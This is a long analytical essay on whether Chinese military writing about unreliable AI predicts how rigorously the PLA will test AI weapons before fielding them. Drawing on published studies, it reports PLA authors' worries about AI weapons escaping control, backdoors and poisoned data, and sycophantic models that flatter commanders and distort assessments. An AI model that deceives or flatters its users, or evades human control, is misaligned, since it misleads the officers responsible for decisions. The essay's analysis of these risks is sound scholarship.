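# Does Chinese military caution about AI predict how well China will test its weapons before fielding them?

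## What Chinese military authors say about unreliable AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party rather than the state, through the Central Military Commission chaired by Xi Jinping. In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its official term for building artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, command and support. In Chinese doctrine, this is the last of three overlapping stages of modernization, after mechanization (modern vehicles, ships and aircraft) and informatization (digital networks and precision strike). Many Chinese strategists see intelligentization as a rare chance to overtake the United States.

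Alongside more optimistic work, Chinese officers, academy researchers and arms-industry engineers publish warnings that AI weapons are unreliable, that people can neither explain nor fully control the weapons' decisions, and that the PLA lacks adequate ways to test them. Analysts disagree about whether these warnings predict the standard a Chinese AI weapon will have to meet before it enters service. Some read them as real restraint, some as a message to foreigners, and some as a bid for research money. The answer matters outside China because one argument for fielding American AI weapons quickly is that China will not wait until its own are reliable.

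### The bar in question

A military uses test and evaluation to find out whether a new weapon works. It starts with technical trials, which check, for example, whether the seeker finds the target and the data link holds, and then runs trials in realistic use. The fielding standard is the evidence of performance and control that the military in practice requires from these trials before the weapon enters service, even if the standard is unwritten.

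The written rule, peacetime practice and wartime practice can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulation requires a drone to recognize its target under jamming in nineteen out of twenty trials. The programme runs late, and the service accepts the drone after it succeeds in only fifteen, with a promise of better software. Fifteen is then the peacetime standard in practice. In a war, with stocks running down, the same service may send drones straight from the factory to the front without any jamming trials.

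A complaint in a journal article that China has no standard for testing AI weapons before fielding them is decent evidence that no written rule exists. It is weaker evidence about peacetime practice, because a programme office can test strictly without a rule or laxly despite having one, and very weak evidence about wartime practice.

### How much authority each source has

The weight of a warning also depends on who issues it. The table ranks Chinese sources by how closely they bind the PLA itself.

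| Source | Who writes | Who approves | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission regulations and plans | Departments of the Commission | The Commission, under Xi | PLA units; the public sees only part |
| *PLA Daily* | Officers, academy staff, the paper's own commentators | Editors who answer to the Commission | The whole force; other state media reprint it |
| Texts and journals of PLA academies | Military researchers and instructors | The academy that publishes them | Officers in training, other researchers |
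| Defence-industry journals | Engineers at state arms firms and institutes | The firm or institute that runs the journal | Engineers, project offices |
| Civilian scholarship | University and think-tank academics | Journal editors, within the Party's limits on speech | Academics, officials, some foreigners |
| Diplomatic papers | Foreign Ministry officials | The Ministry and the Party leadership | Foreign governments |

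Diplomatic papers state China's position abroad, but they rank last as evidence because the Foreign Ministry neither commands the PLA nor accepts its weapons. Civilian scholars can be just as removed from PLA weapons testing. In September 2026 Shen Yi of Fudan University told a Chinese state newspaper's English edition that military AI becomes risky when speed takes precedence over verification. He was talking about the United States (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*), so his remark is not evidence about Chinese trials.

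Foreigners seldom see the documents in the top row, which would settle much of the question. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan, and they called the writings of its theorists "not authoritative". Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), still found no official guidance on how the PLA means to fight an intelligentized war. Analysts therefore rely on the sources in the rows below.

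Some academy texts come close to doctrine. The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, described intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) regards this as a decisive doctrinal turn. That gives the book more standing than an article by one instructor at the same university, but it covers how China should expect to fight and sets no requirements that weapons must meet.

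*PLA Daily* is the highest-ranking source that outsiders can read in bulk. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) describes it as the Commission's authoritative official newspaper, with four articles on military theory on a typical Tuesday or Thursday. Serving officers often write these articles. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, lists contributors from an air defence brigade, a provincial military district, the Academy of Military Sciences and two military universities. None of these bodies decides whether a weapon enters service.

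The more authoritative sources also tend to be less candid. Wang and colleagues observe that newspapers put more weight on political correctness and propaganda than academic journals do, and may deliberately leave out weaknesses that the Party would find inconvenient. So of the sources we can read, the one closest to the Commission has the strongest reasons not to report that a weapon failed its trials. The journals are franker, but it is much harder to show that anyone with power over procurement reads them.

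### The journals, 2020 to 2022

Bresnick's study is the fullest account of the complaints. He searched the main Chinese academic database, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He found 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022 and read them in full. His findings rest mainly on the 59 that covered barriers to building or fielding military AI, of which 20 were by PLA affiliates and 16 by people in the arms industry.

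The largest group of his examples concerns explainability, a person's ability to find out why a system reached its result. Authors call it one of the main bottlenecks in AI development. They blame the "black box" of machine learning, in which the reasons for an output are hidden in a neural network's parameters, and one warns specifically against using such algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. Several argue that officers will not trust a recommendation if they cannot see the grounds for it.

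One author says the military use of AI needs restrictions because people may be unable to control it, and another doubts that people can ever control AI systems completely. Several link loss of control to escalation in a crisis. Complaints about reliability range from the general point that AI and autonomous weapons still have serious limitations to the fear that an unreliable weapon could start a war between great powers. Others point to adversarial samples, which are inputs an enemy designs to make a model err, and to AI's inability to tell combatants from civilians.

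Chinese military authors attribute many of these faults to a lack of data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy report that some military data exists only on paper. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system may behave differently in battle than it did in training. The shortage also limits testing, because a trial can only be as realistic as the conditions its organizers know how to recreate.

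The complaints about testing are the most relevant to the fielding standard. Several authors argue that a full evaluation of an autonomous weapon is impossible because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet. Other complaints are that trials are expensive and can be dangerous, that standards for testing intelligent weapons are missing, and that there is no settled way to measure how intelligent a system is, which leaves its users with little basis for trust. Some authors add that drones must be tested both individually and as a swarm, because sensors, radio links and software that each pass alone can still fail together.

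Bresnick found that the papers focus more on how China should build a testing system than on the faults of the one it has, because test and evaluation of military AI was a new subject. He also chose not to connect the authors' views with particular Chinese weapons, so his study cannot show whether any of these worries delayed a weapon.

He acknowledges other limits. Authors outside the PLA probably know little about secret programmes, and those inside may not know about the latest work or may be barred from discussing it. He does not claim that any of them has influence. Censors may have removed some articles, and authors may have softened their own. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings. For example, he took a call for better test datasets as a sign that China lacked them. This is a sensible way to read censored literature,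 but it treats some ordinary calls for more research as admissions of weakness.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a second study of the same database, gives a very different impression. It covers 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and concludes that caution is "rarely reflected" in them and that the overwhelming majority urge China to act quickly. Its notable exception is a 2022 article in the magazine *Military Digest* by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned against hasty adoption and thought AI might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the force.

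The search terms explain part of the gap. People who write about "strategic stability" have usually come to the subject because they fear accidental war, whereas papers with "intelligent" and "military" in the title tend to be written by enthusiasts, as the second study acknowledges. The two studies also looked for different things. Bresnick collected barriers. An engineer who reports that target recognition fails in cluttered terrain and asks for better algorithms has named a barrier without advising anyone to wait. Bresnick found that 45 percent of the authors or author teams (59 of 130 papers) discussed obstacles, but this doesn't show that 45 percent wanted the PLA to hold back. He writes that "at least one" expert explicitly advises care in applying military AI.

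### *PLA Daily* in 2023

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, about 370 in all, and found that 132 dealt with intelligentization or the military use of AI. Of these, 40 argued for using AI in command decisions and 27 for using it in unmanned weapons. Another 14 concerned operations to influence what an enemy's population thinks and feels, and ten concerned tracking events on the battlefield.

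Many of the articles, he reports, describe dangers of unmanned weapons. The weapons may escape control and act against their operator's intention, or malfunction because of accidental or planted bias in their training data. They also raise the risk of an unintended first strike, and operations may move too fast for political leaders in a crisis. Several authors examine large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and find that they give only random answers on military matters outside their training data. Others note that most battlefield data is unlabeled, which makes it hard to train on, and that the enemy has falsified some of it. Some want to require a person to take part in the decision, known as a human in the loop, so that a weapon cannot kill indiscriminately.

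Takagi counts the articles on each use of AI but says only that there are "many" warnings, so his study does not show how common they are. He does not list test and evaluation among the dangers. The closest he comes is one article's call to prevent flaws in design and manufacture. The officers who wrote for the Commission's newspaper in 2023 worried about control in battle, while concern about how to prove a weapon reliable beforehand appears mostly in the journals.

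He also argues that the army still bets on AI despite knowing its problems because the authors expect AI to create a new kind of war in which those problems no longer matter. One author compares them to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced carriages. Anyone who reasons this way can acknowledge every fault of today's AI and still see no reason to delay.

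### Journals and newspapers, 2024 to 2025

The RAND review by Wang and colleagues covers more than 100 items from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 journals in which PLA-affiliated researchers publish and from news media including *PLA Daily*. Most of the research concerns the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and a much smaller share concerns logistics.

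The review groups the difficulties that PLA authors raise under three headings. First, data is scarce, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, and algorithms are not good enough to make up for the shortage. Second, commanders do not understand AI well enough to use it. Third, AI creates new weaknesses: hidden backdoors, false signals that deceive a system, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the algorithm selects. Some authors also worry that AI will make mistakes no person would make, and that human supervisors may miss these mistakes because they cannot imagine them.

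Wang and colleagues also found little in this literature about escalation or AI that escapes human control, both of which are prominent in Bresnick's sample. They cannot tell whether PLA researchers lack interest in these subjects, write about them in classified journals, or leave them to civilians. Sampling probably also explains part of the difference, because journals such as *Acta Armamentarii* and *Tactical Missile Technology* publish engineering research, and a scholar of nuclear stability would send a paper elsewhere.

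The review has weaknesses. The team used each journal it found to find the next, and relied on abstracts or summaries when the full text was not online. It also had no evidence on whether PLA academic research reliably indicates what the PLA will later field, and listed this as a question for future work.

### The same authors want the weapons

Nearly all of these authors favour building AI weapons. The scholars in Bresnick's sample repeatedly call AI a "double-edged sword", but he concludes that they appear to support developing it because they see it as China's best chance of beating its adversaries in a future war. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes a debate in which PLA thinkers expect AI to share command and decisions with human officers as a matter of course.

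Chinese military researchers sometimes express both caution and ambition about AI in the same article. Pei, Shi and Huo, whom the RAND review quotes at length, are researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. In 2024 they warned that once "an individual hegemonic country" deploys autonomous weapons widely, it will find military intervention easier, and the weapons may set off an arms race. They also predicted that swarms of unmanned systems will increasingly become the "main actors" in war, and their objection is to another country having such weapons first.

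*PLA Daily* has published the same mixture. It has told readers for years that AI cannot replace commanders, though in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that this line will last. In January 2025 the newspaper also published an article by two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. They proposed a system that would rate the available weapons against a list of targets, assign the strikes and close the kill chain autonomously. Some of the authors Takagi read in 2023 went further and foresaw a phase in which AI dominates battlefield decisions.

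### Which complaints have lasted

Bresnick's sample ends within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and parts of it are out of date. Authors at that time described AI as "weak", fit only for narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and unable to reason beyond calculation. That description does not fit the models of 2026, and an officer who distrusted AI for those reasons in 2021 may have changed his mind since.

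The complaint about data has been the most persistent. It appears in all three samples, and its main cause is that China has no recent war to learn from, which better models do not change. Wang and colleagues point out that the PLA can best get the data it lacks by deploying AI systems in exercises or in combat. An officer who believes that only use will make a weapon reliable therefore has a reason to field it before it is reliable.

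Chinese military authors have also continued to worry about reliability, though their specific concerns have changed. In 2025 a team at the PLA's logistics engineering university wrote about robots that could carry supplies and repair equipment in the field, and listed the reliability of algorithms among the reasons AI cannot yet do this work. In March of that year *PLA Daily* published a warning about hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models produce. In June 2026 the newspaper described sycophancy, a model's tendency to bend facts towards what its user already believes, as a "severe threat", according to Liu (2026) in the *South China Morning Post* report *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

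The remedies in that article are known only at second hand, from Sputnik Arabic's *الجيش الصيني يحذر من خطر كارثي للذكاء الاصطناعي في العمليات العسكرية* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the Hong Kong paper's report. According to the summary, a system on a sensitive task should display its assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion and the level of risk, different models should check one another, and people should review the result and keep the final decision. If the summary is accurate, these remedies are more specific than most cautionary writing, and a tester could turn parts of them into requirements. But they concern software that advises commanders, and a missile's guidance system raises different problems.

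Arms designers have the same worry. *Навіть Китай не довіряє своєму ШІ*, the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo's retelling of another *South China Morning Post* story, describes a paper by Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer with ties to the Chengdu institute that designs China's newest fighters. Zhang warned that a language model might invent the characteristics of enemy radars, and that an aircraft's design would then be based on the error. He proposed verified databases and cross-checks between competing models, and did not suggest giving up AI. This account is two steps removed from Zhang's paper and should carry only modest weight.

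The evidence that worries about explainability persist is weaker than it appears. Yuan's May 2026 survey, *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports Chinese concern that, because AI is a "black box", it is hard for either side in a crisis to predict what the other's AI will do. But the Chinese article he cites for this dates from 2022.

The complaints about testing are even harder to trace after that year. Wang and colleagues do not include the lack of test standards or the impossibility of testing every scenario among the main difficulties they identify in writing from 2024 and 2025. They do cite related technical work, such as a design for a platform to pool equipment test data and a framework from the PLA Army Research Institute for assessing the vulnerability of AI systems. Chinese military authors may have solved the problem, moved the discussion out of public view or lost interest,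 and the published record does not show which.

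## The case that the caution is real restraint

Complaints about testing become hard to find in Chinese military writing after 2022, but it has become more common for writers to insist that a human commander make the final decision. If this caution is real restraint, the PLA as an institution believes both the complaints and the insistence on human command, and will act on them. Chinese AI weapons would then enter service late, after demanding trials, and people would still decide whether to fire.

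For the caution to be real restraint, officers need only want weapons that work and the Party an army that obeys. Chinese officers don't have to be more scrupulous than officers elsewhere. Both motives are reasons to hold weapons back, though not always the same weapons, and only the officers' motive has much to do with testing.

### Weapons that work and an army that obeys

The professional motive comes from the consequences of failure. Suppose a brigade receives a drone that recognizes vehicles by itself, and in its first battle the drone destroys one of the brigade's own trucks. The operators would stop trusting it and either leave it on the ground or check every target by hand, losing the speed the PLA bought it for. An officer who foresees this will want proof that the drone works before he accepts it, because he will command the troops beside it and answer for their deaths.

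PLA writers have given similar reasons in the Commission's newspaper. In May 2020 Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei wrote in *PLA Daily* that when several sides use AI systems on one battlefield, the systems will make each other's surroundings more complex, and accidents and mistakes will become more likely. They added that careful design cannot remove the danger, because enemies in war routinely break into each other's systems and can poison the data. A 2026 article on uncertainty in command argues that AI lets headquarters see further and calculate faster, but that uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command and becomes harder to see.

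Some officers also doubt simulation, the most obvious substitute for combat experience. On the same newspaper page as Xu and Yang, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang wrote that the credibility of combat simulations is in dispute and that their predictions are often badly wrong. They attributed some of the errors to faulty data or models and others to the randomness of war, which no correction removes. They wanted staff to use simulations to understand a problem, not to forecast its result, and they wanted people to take back the modeling of command decisions and damage from the computer. They were writing about war games, but a tester who shares their doubts would not accept a weapon on simulated results alone.

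The Party has a political motive for restraint that is unrelated to accidents. It regards its command of the army as absolute and enforces it through people, including political officers and discipline inspectors who can watch, question and remove a commander. These methods don't work on a weapon that picks its own targets. The Party would therefore keep firing decisions away from machines, much as it has kept nuclear warheads under tight central custody.

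The table shows what each motive, taken alone, would lead the PLA to do.

| Weapon | Professional motive | Political motive |
|---|---|---|
| Well tested; a person approves each strike | Field it | Field it |
| Well tested; it chooses and strikes targets alone | Field it | Hold it back |
| Barely tested; a person approves each strike | Hold it back | Field it |
| Barely tested; it chooses and strikes targets alone | Hold it back | Hold it back |

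If the Party cared only about who gives the order, it would not object to a badly tested missile as long as an officer launched it. So no amount of evidence for this political motive can show that China will test its weapons rigorously.

### Eight years of *PLA Daily*

The largest body of evidence for restraint comes from Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University. He collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control. He sorted these by searching their full texts for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, without using human readers or classification software. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine, in phrases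 such as "the commander decides".

By this count, 45 articles affirmed the commander's authority in 2018 and 153 did so in 2025, a 3.4-fold rise. But the newspaper's coverage of AI also grew quickly. Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share with an explicit affirmation rose from a little under 5 percent to about 6 percent. Articles that link AI with command roughly tripled, and the share among those barely changed. This fairly steady rate still supports the restraint reading, because an affirmation made only for show might have become less common as enthusiasm for AI grew.

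A keyword count cannot distinguish an author who endorses keeping a "human in the loop" from one who uses the phrase to describe American policy, or who thinks the PLA will eventually stop needing one. Lim accepts that his numbers measure how often the newspaper uses certain framings and are not a close reading of each article.

He also compared the language the authors use to defend human command. References to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber references to Party leadership or political control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against treating this as strong support for the professional motive over the political one, because professional duty and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's role in operational terms may also be protecting the officer corps against political interference.

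The operational language has another limit as evidence about testing. The argument Lim finds most consistently is that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war, because nobody can hold an algorithm to account. That would be true even of a machine that never made a mistake, so even the non-political case for human command is mostly about accountability and less about reliability.

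Lim argues that articles in an official newspaper cannot show what officers privately think, but do show which position the institution has repeatedly approved and declined to revise. He calls this evidence of "institutional commitment" and not of sincerity. A commitment can restrain people who do not believe in it. An officer who wants to refuse a fully autonomous weapon can cite eight years of approved text, and a rival who wants the weapon has to explain why the text no longer applies. But newspaper articles have no force in a contract or a trial.

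This position held through 2026. An article on the skills commanders need credits algorithms with speed and pattern recognition but leaves value judgments and ultimate responsibility to people. Officials also repeat the position to foreigners. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that relevant weapons must always remain under human control, though he was criticizing the United States at the time (MGR Online, *จีนเตือนสหรัฐฯ อย่าให้ AI ตัดสิน "เป็นตาย" ในสมรภูมิ หวั่นซ้ำรอยหนังไซไฟชื่อดัง*, 2026, in Thai).

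These authors' idea of human control also allows a good deal of autonomy. They describe a progression from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, where the weapon acts unless somebody stops it, and then to a human out of the loop. Lim reports that commanders may delegate "bounded autonomy" as long as they can still intervene. A swarm that attacks on its own while an officer watches a screen could meet that condition.

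### "Autonomy or control"

Metcalf (2022) makes the best-known version of the political argument in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*. He argues that the PLA's main difficulty is gaining the advantages of autonomous weapons while meeting the Party's demand for absolute control of the PLA. An operator who uses an autonomous weapon must at some point "relinquish" control to software, which he says current PLA doctrine does not allow. The PLA defines military ethics as conduct that follows the Party's guidance, so a weapon outside anyone's command is an ethical problem even if it hits the right target.

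His clearest example of an open dispute is a *PLA Daily* column from March 2021, in which two writers, Liang and Hong, debated whether unmanned systems will take the leading role in future wars. Liang thought they would, and expected them to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. He saw intelligent weapons as the next step in a long history of military improvement.

Hong replied that people design the systems, start the wars and command the operations, and that more intelligent weapons call for more high-level commanders. He added that American drone strikes had killed many civilians, and that fighting from a distance lowers the threshold for war and weakens moral restraint. He argued that an army can apply its ethical principles only if people keep the "right to fire." The column declared no winner and ended by noting that many questions about intelligentized warfare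 remained open.

Metcalf infers that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not made up its mind. That is reasonable for 2021, since editors who answer to the Commission would hardly print a case for mostly unmanned combat if the Party had already ruled it out. The inference also weakens the restraint reading a little, because Liang's side should not have been open to debate if human control were settled doctrine.

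PLA researchers have raised related worries in academic journals. In 2019 specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences asked how to write rules for unmanned vehicles when an algorithm makes the choice, and who would be responsible if an intelligent weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. They also worried about a superintelligence that might enslave humanity. In 2021 Zhang and Yang of the National University of Defense Technology concluded in PLA-funded research that the best current weapon combines people and machines, with human judgment providing safety and stability and the machine providing the benefits of automation.

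Zhang and Yang cited only foreign publications. Metcalf thinks this is typical. A PLA researcher who believes that accountability is a problem will often summarize Western scholars who say so, because recommending a policy is the Party's prerogative. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, also of the National University of Defense Technology, did something similar when they reviewed a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. They said its central question was whether to hand life-and-death decisions to machines, and called the book a useful reference despite the limits of its author's position.

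If Metcalf is right about this habit, Chinese caution runs deeper than the explicit statements suggest. But a researcher who is only keeping up with foreign literature would write much the same article, so a reader looking for hidden concern could find it where there is none.

The evidence for the Party's role is also indirect. Metcalf found that none of his sources on AI ethics discussed Party considerations, and he suggests that the Party's involvement may go without saying. Lim's 20-to-one ratio, from a much larger sample, is consistent with Metcalf's finding. Outside analysts have inferred the political mechanism from how the Party runs its army, and Chinese authors seldom state it when they write about AI. The inference is still strong, because the Party's insistence on control is among the best-documented facts about the PLA, but the cautionary writing adds little support for it.

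Metcalf did not expect the restraint to be permanent. He wrote that in the near term the PLA would use AI to improve existing capabilities and would not field fully autonomous systems. But he would be surprised if it did not add such weapons once it was satisfied that it had solved the control problem, whatever China says in public. The fullest statement of the political argument therefore predicts a delay whose length is unknown and depends on the PLA's own judgment.

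### The warning about flattery

The June 2026 *PLA Daily* article on sycophancy is better evidence of the professional motive because it is about whether the software gives accurate answers. The article blames training methods and human feedback, as Liu reports, and warns that a sycophantic model can distort assessments and leave out alternatives. The danger grows as the PLA brings generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and war games, and the article lists miscalculation, losses and collateral damage among the possible results.

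*CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, from AGC Communication News, reports that a writer in the Commission's newspaper proposed testing military models' factual reliability under pressure, and training them against sycophancy, before deployment. The writer also wanted adversarial war games to become standard procedure. The Italian outlet took its account from the *Times of India*, so the exact wording is uncertain. If the account is right, the writer was asking for a specific kind of test before fielding, though only for advisory software.

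Lim's counts suggest that other authors share this worry about evidence. About 340 articles in his collection link AI with training data, sampling or data quality. The annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. Some warn that a model with skewed training data may direct fire at secondary targets. Others describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a narrowly trained model does well in evaluation and badly in use, and so recognize that passing a test may prove little.

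### What a human decision leaves untested

The main objection to the restraint reading is that a rule that a human must decide to attack sets no standard for how well the weapon must work. An officer could launch an anti-ship missile at a warship and meet every requirement of human command. But if engineers had tested its seeker only in calm seas with no other ships nearby, the missile might still turn towards a ferry.

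A human veto may even lower the standard a weapon has to meet. A programme manager who is behind schedule can argue that imperfect target recognition is acceptable because an operator will catch the errors. That argument holds only if the operator has time, independent information and the confidence to overrule the system. In a fast engagement, he may have a few seconds and no information except what the software gives him.

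Defenders of the restraint reading can reasonably reply that a commander cannot take responsibility for a weapon whose behaviour he cannot predict, so an army that takes human responsibility seriously will eventually have to care about reliability too. The sycophancy article argues that if the software shows an officer only what confirms his opinion, his approval is no longer a check, and human control fails even though nobody has removed it.

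The reply shows that a consistent institution would demand both human control and tested reliability, but not that the PLA is consistent. In an April 2020 *PLA Daily* article that Metcalf discusses, Wu and Qiao described how armies can demand the first without the second. When an intelligent weapon fails, blame spreads across designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors, and it becomes hard to say who is responsible. An institution can therefore insist that a commander bears responsibility and still spread the blame among all of them after an accident.

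Human control might also help in a more limited way, by keeping the worst weapons out of service. If the PLA refuses to field anything that kills without human approval, some failures cannot happen, however weak its testing. This is probably the most secure prediction that follows if the caution is real restraint. But it concerns a class of weapon that Chinese writers already treat as special, and it does not show how well the PLA will test the missiles, drones and decision aids that people nominally control.

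### When speed matters more

PLA authors also give reasons why competition might override caution. In 2020, Xu and Yang warned that it was hard to guarantee that AI systems would be robust and predictable while the technology was immature. They then predicted that states would take the risk anyway, because AI promises strategic advantage and no great power dares fall behind. They called this a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each side acts in its own interest and both end up worse off. They named no country and made no exception for China.

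Another writer, in *PLA Daily* (2021), objected that decisions based only on a commander's experience are dull and slow. He wrote that the time from observing to acting fell from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and to almost nothing for the armed drones over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. A 2026 article on the state of military intelligentization opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances change warfare almost by force, often against the will of commanders.

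These passages weaken the restraint reading less than they seem to. A writer who calls unaided judgment slow may only want better software for the commander. *PLA Daily* (2023) carried a complaint that unmanned vehicles had too little autonomy, but its author wanted them to hold formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from crewed vehicles without constant supervision, so people would still assign the tasks. The Xu and Yang passage is harder to reconcile with restraint, because they describe states that see the reliability problem clearly and go ahead anyway.

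### Purges and distrust of officers

The political motive may also work against caution. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August 2026, Zhang Shengmin was the only one left of the six members Xi appointed to the Commission in 2022. He is a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

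Lim argues that the purges and the PLA's turn to AI both come from Xi's distrust of his officers, and that AI is a bet that machines can make up for what the purges have removed. He takes up a suggestion by Bresnick and two co-authors, who work from procurement records, that leaders may want AI decision aids to compensate for a weak officer corps. Before the January announcement, Nouwens (2025) reached a related conclusion in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writing that if corruption persists at high rank, the leadership could seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyal officers. She also listed reliability, bias and untrustworthy data among the obstacles, and considered such systems a distant prospect.

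A leader who has just removed most of his high command may find software more obedient than officers, who can conceal, delay and conspire. His wish for control would then be a reason to adopt AI, whereas the political argument assumed that the Party trusts people more than machines because it can supervise people.

Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for replacing commanders with AI. He thinks the newspaper's position would not change easily, and that leaders who adopted such a policy would be imposing it on the PLA against its stated position. This supports the view that the PLA has endorsed restraint, but weakens the prediction that the restraint will last, because the newspaper ultimately answers to Xi.

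A better defence separates AI at headquarters from AI in weapons. Xi could use AI to check his generals' advice and still require a human order, traceable to him, before anything fires. Using more AI in command but allowing weapons little autonomy would keep decisions in his hands and comply with the stated rule about final authority. If so, his political motive still predicts restraint about letting weapons fire on their own, but it does not protect against badly tested software at headquarters, and a wrong assessment there can start a battle.

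The purges threaten the professional motive too. An officer can insist on proof only if he can safely report bad news. The Commission's disciplinary regulations of late 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so its leaders know that units invent good results. Lim notes that such reports will become data for military AI. None of the articles he searched connects pressure to misreport with the quality of that data, though he allows that their authors may see the connection and be unable to publish it.

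He thinks the damage is concentrated in decision aids that depend on reports from units, and that targeting systems trained on sensor data are much less affected. That is probably right about training, but people in the same army also write the trial reports on missiles and drones. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to record a pass. Defenders of the restraint reading can answer that the Commission has at least made falsification an offence, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted good results on paper. How far the rule protects a tester who fails a favoured weapon depends on who reads his report and how they treat him, and neither Lim's corpus nor Metcalf's articles includes such a case.

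## The case that the caution is aimed at foreign audiences

An army whose officers hide bad results from their own superiors may also want foreigners to believe it is careful. Under the signaling interpretation, Chinese officials publish warnings about military AI to influence foreign governments and publics. The warnings could still be accurate, but a government trying to influence foreigners would publish them whether or not the PLA tested its weapons well. Foreign readers therefore could not tell from them what standard the PLA requires weapons to meet before fielding them.

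*Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, makes this argument about autonomous weapons. Ellis coded 15 Chinese texts for international audiences and 16 for domestic ones, line by line. She concluded that Beijing deliberately tailors its language to each audience so that it can appear committed to international rules while staying free to govern its weapons as it likes. The sample is small, and differences between the two sets of texts can show tailoring without showing the intention behind it. She also found appeals for human control in both sets, which is evidence against the view that Beijing makes them only to foreign audiences.

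### What Beijing could gain

Evidence that China is waiting would weaken the American case for fielding AI weapons quickly and might slow their deployment. Many states aligned with neither country want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and China can hope for their support on other matters if it shares their worries. Careful language also makes the United States look reckless by comparison and might reassure neighbours such as Japan and the Philippines.

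The best-supported of these aims is the appeal to non-aligned states. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Mokry (2025) thinks China's latest arms control white paper deliberately stresses fairness and developing countries' rights to appeal to governments that feel shut out of existing export controls. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from India's Takshashila Institution, interprets China's 2021 position paper on military AI as reflecting a more general wish to look like a responsible power.

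There is much less evidence that China wants to reassure its neighbours. China published the white paper on 27 November 2025. Within two weeks, Chinese and Russian bombers had flown together near Japan, and Japan had counted about 100 takeoffs and landings in two days from the Chinese carrier *Liaoning*, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng in *PLA Watch*, the Asia Society's monthly newsletter on the Chinese military. They also describe a joint exercise in Pakistan with drone swarms and loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to attack. The white paper had just listed drone swarms among the developments that worry the international community.

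To deter Taiwan and the United States, China wants them to believe that its weapons work, so it has little reason to tell them that its target recognition fails in clutter. It can safely tell them that a Chinese officer will always give the order to fire. If officials are writing for foreigners, we should expect them to say a lot about human control and very little about Chinese weapons that fail. China's diplomatic papers fit that pattern closely.

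### Cheap words and costly ones

A statement is evidence of caution only if a careless government would be less likely to make it than a careful one. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts with even odds that China will test its AI weapons thoroughly. A careful China would call for prudence at the UN with a probability of, say, 95 percent. A careless China would do so with a probability of, say, 90 percent, because it can make the call without changing how it tests weapons. After reading the call, the analyst should raise the chance of thorough testing only from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

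Now suppose China invites foreign officers to watch the trials of a new drone. Few militaries would do this, and a careless one would be especially reluctant because the visitors would see the failures. If a careful China would issue the invitation 20 percent of the time and a careless one 2 percent, the analyst's estimate of the chance that China is careful rises from 50 percent to 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91 percent. The invitation is a costly signal, meaning one that a government without the quality it advertises would lose too much by sending. If China doesn't issue the invitation, the estimate falls only to about 45 percent, since careful militaries usually keep their trials secret too. So the lack of costly signals from China is weak evidence that it tests badly.

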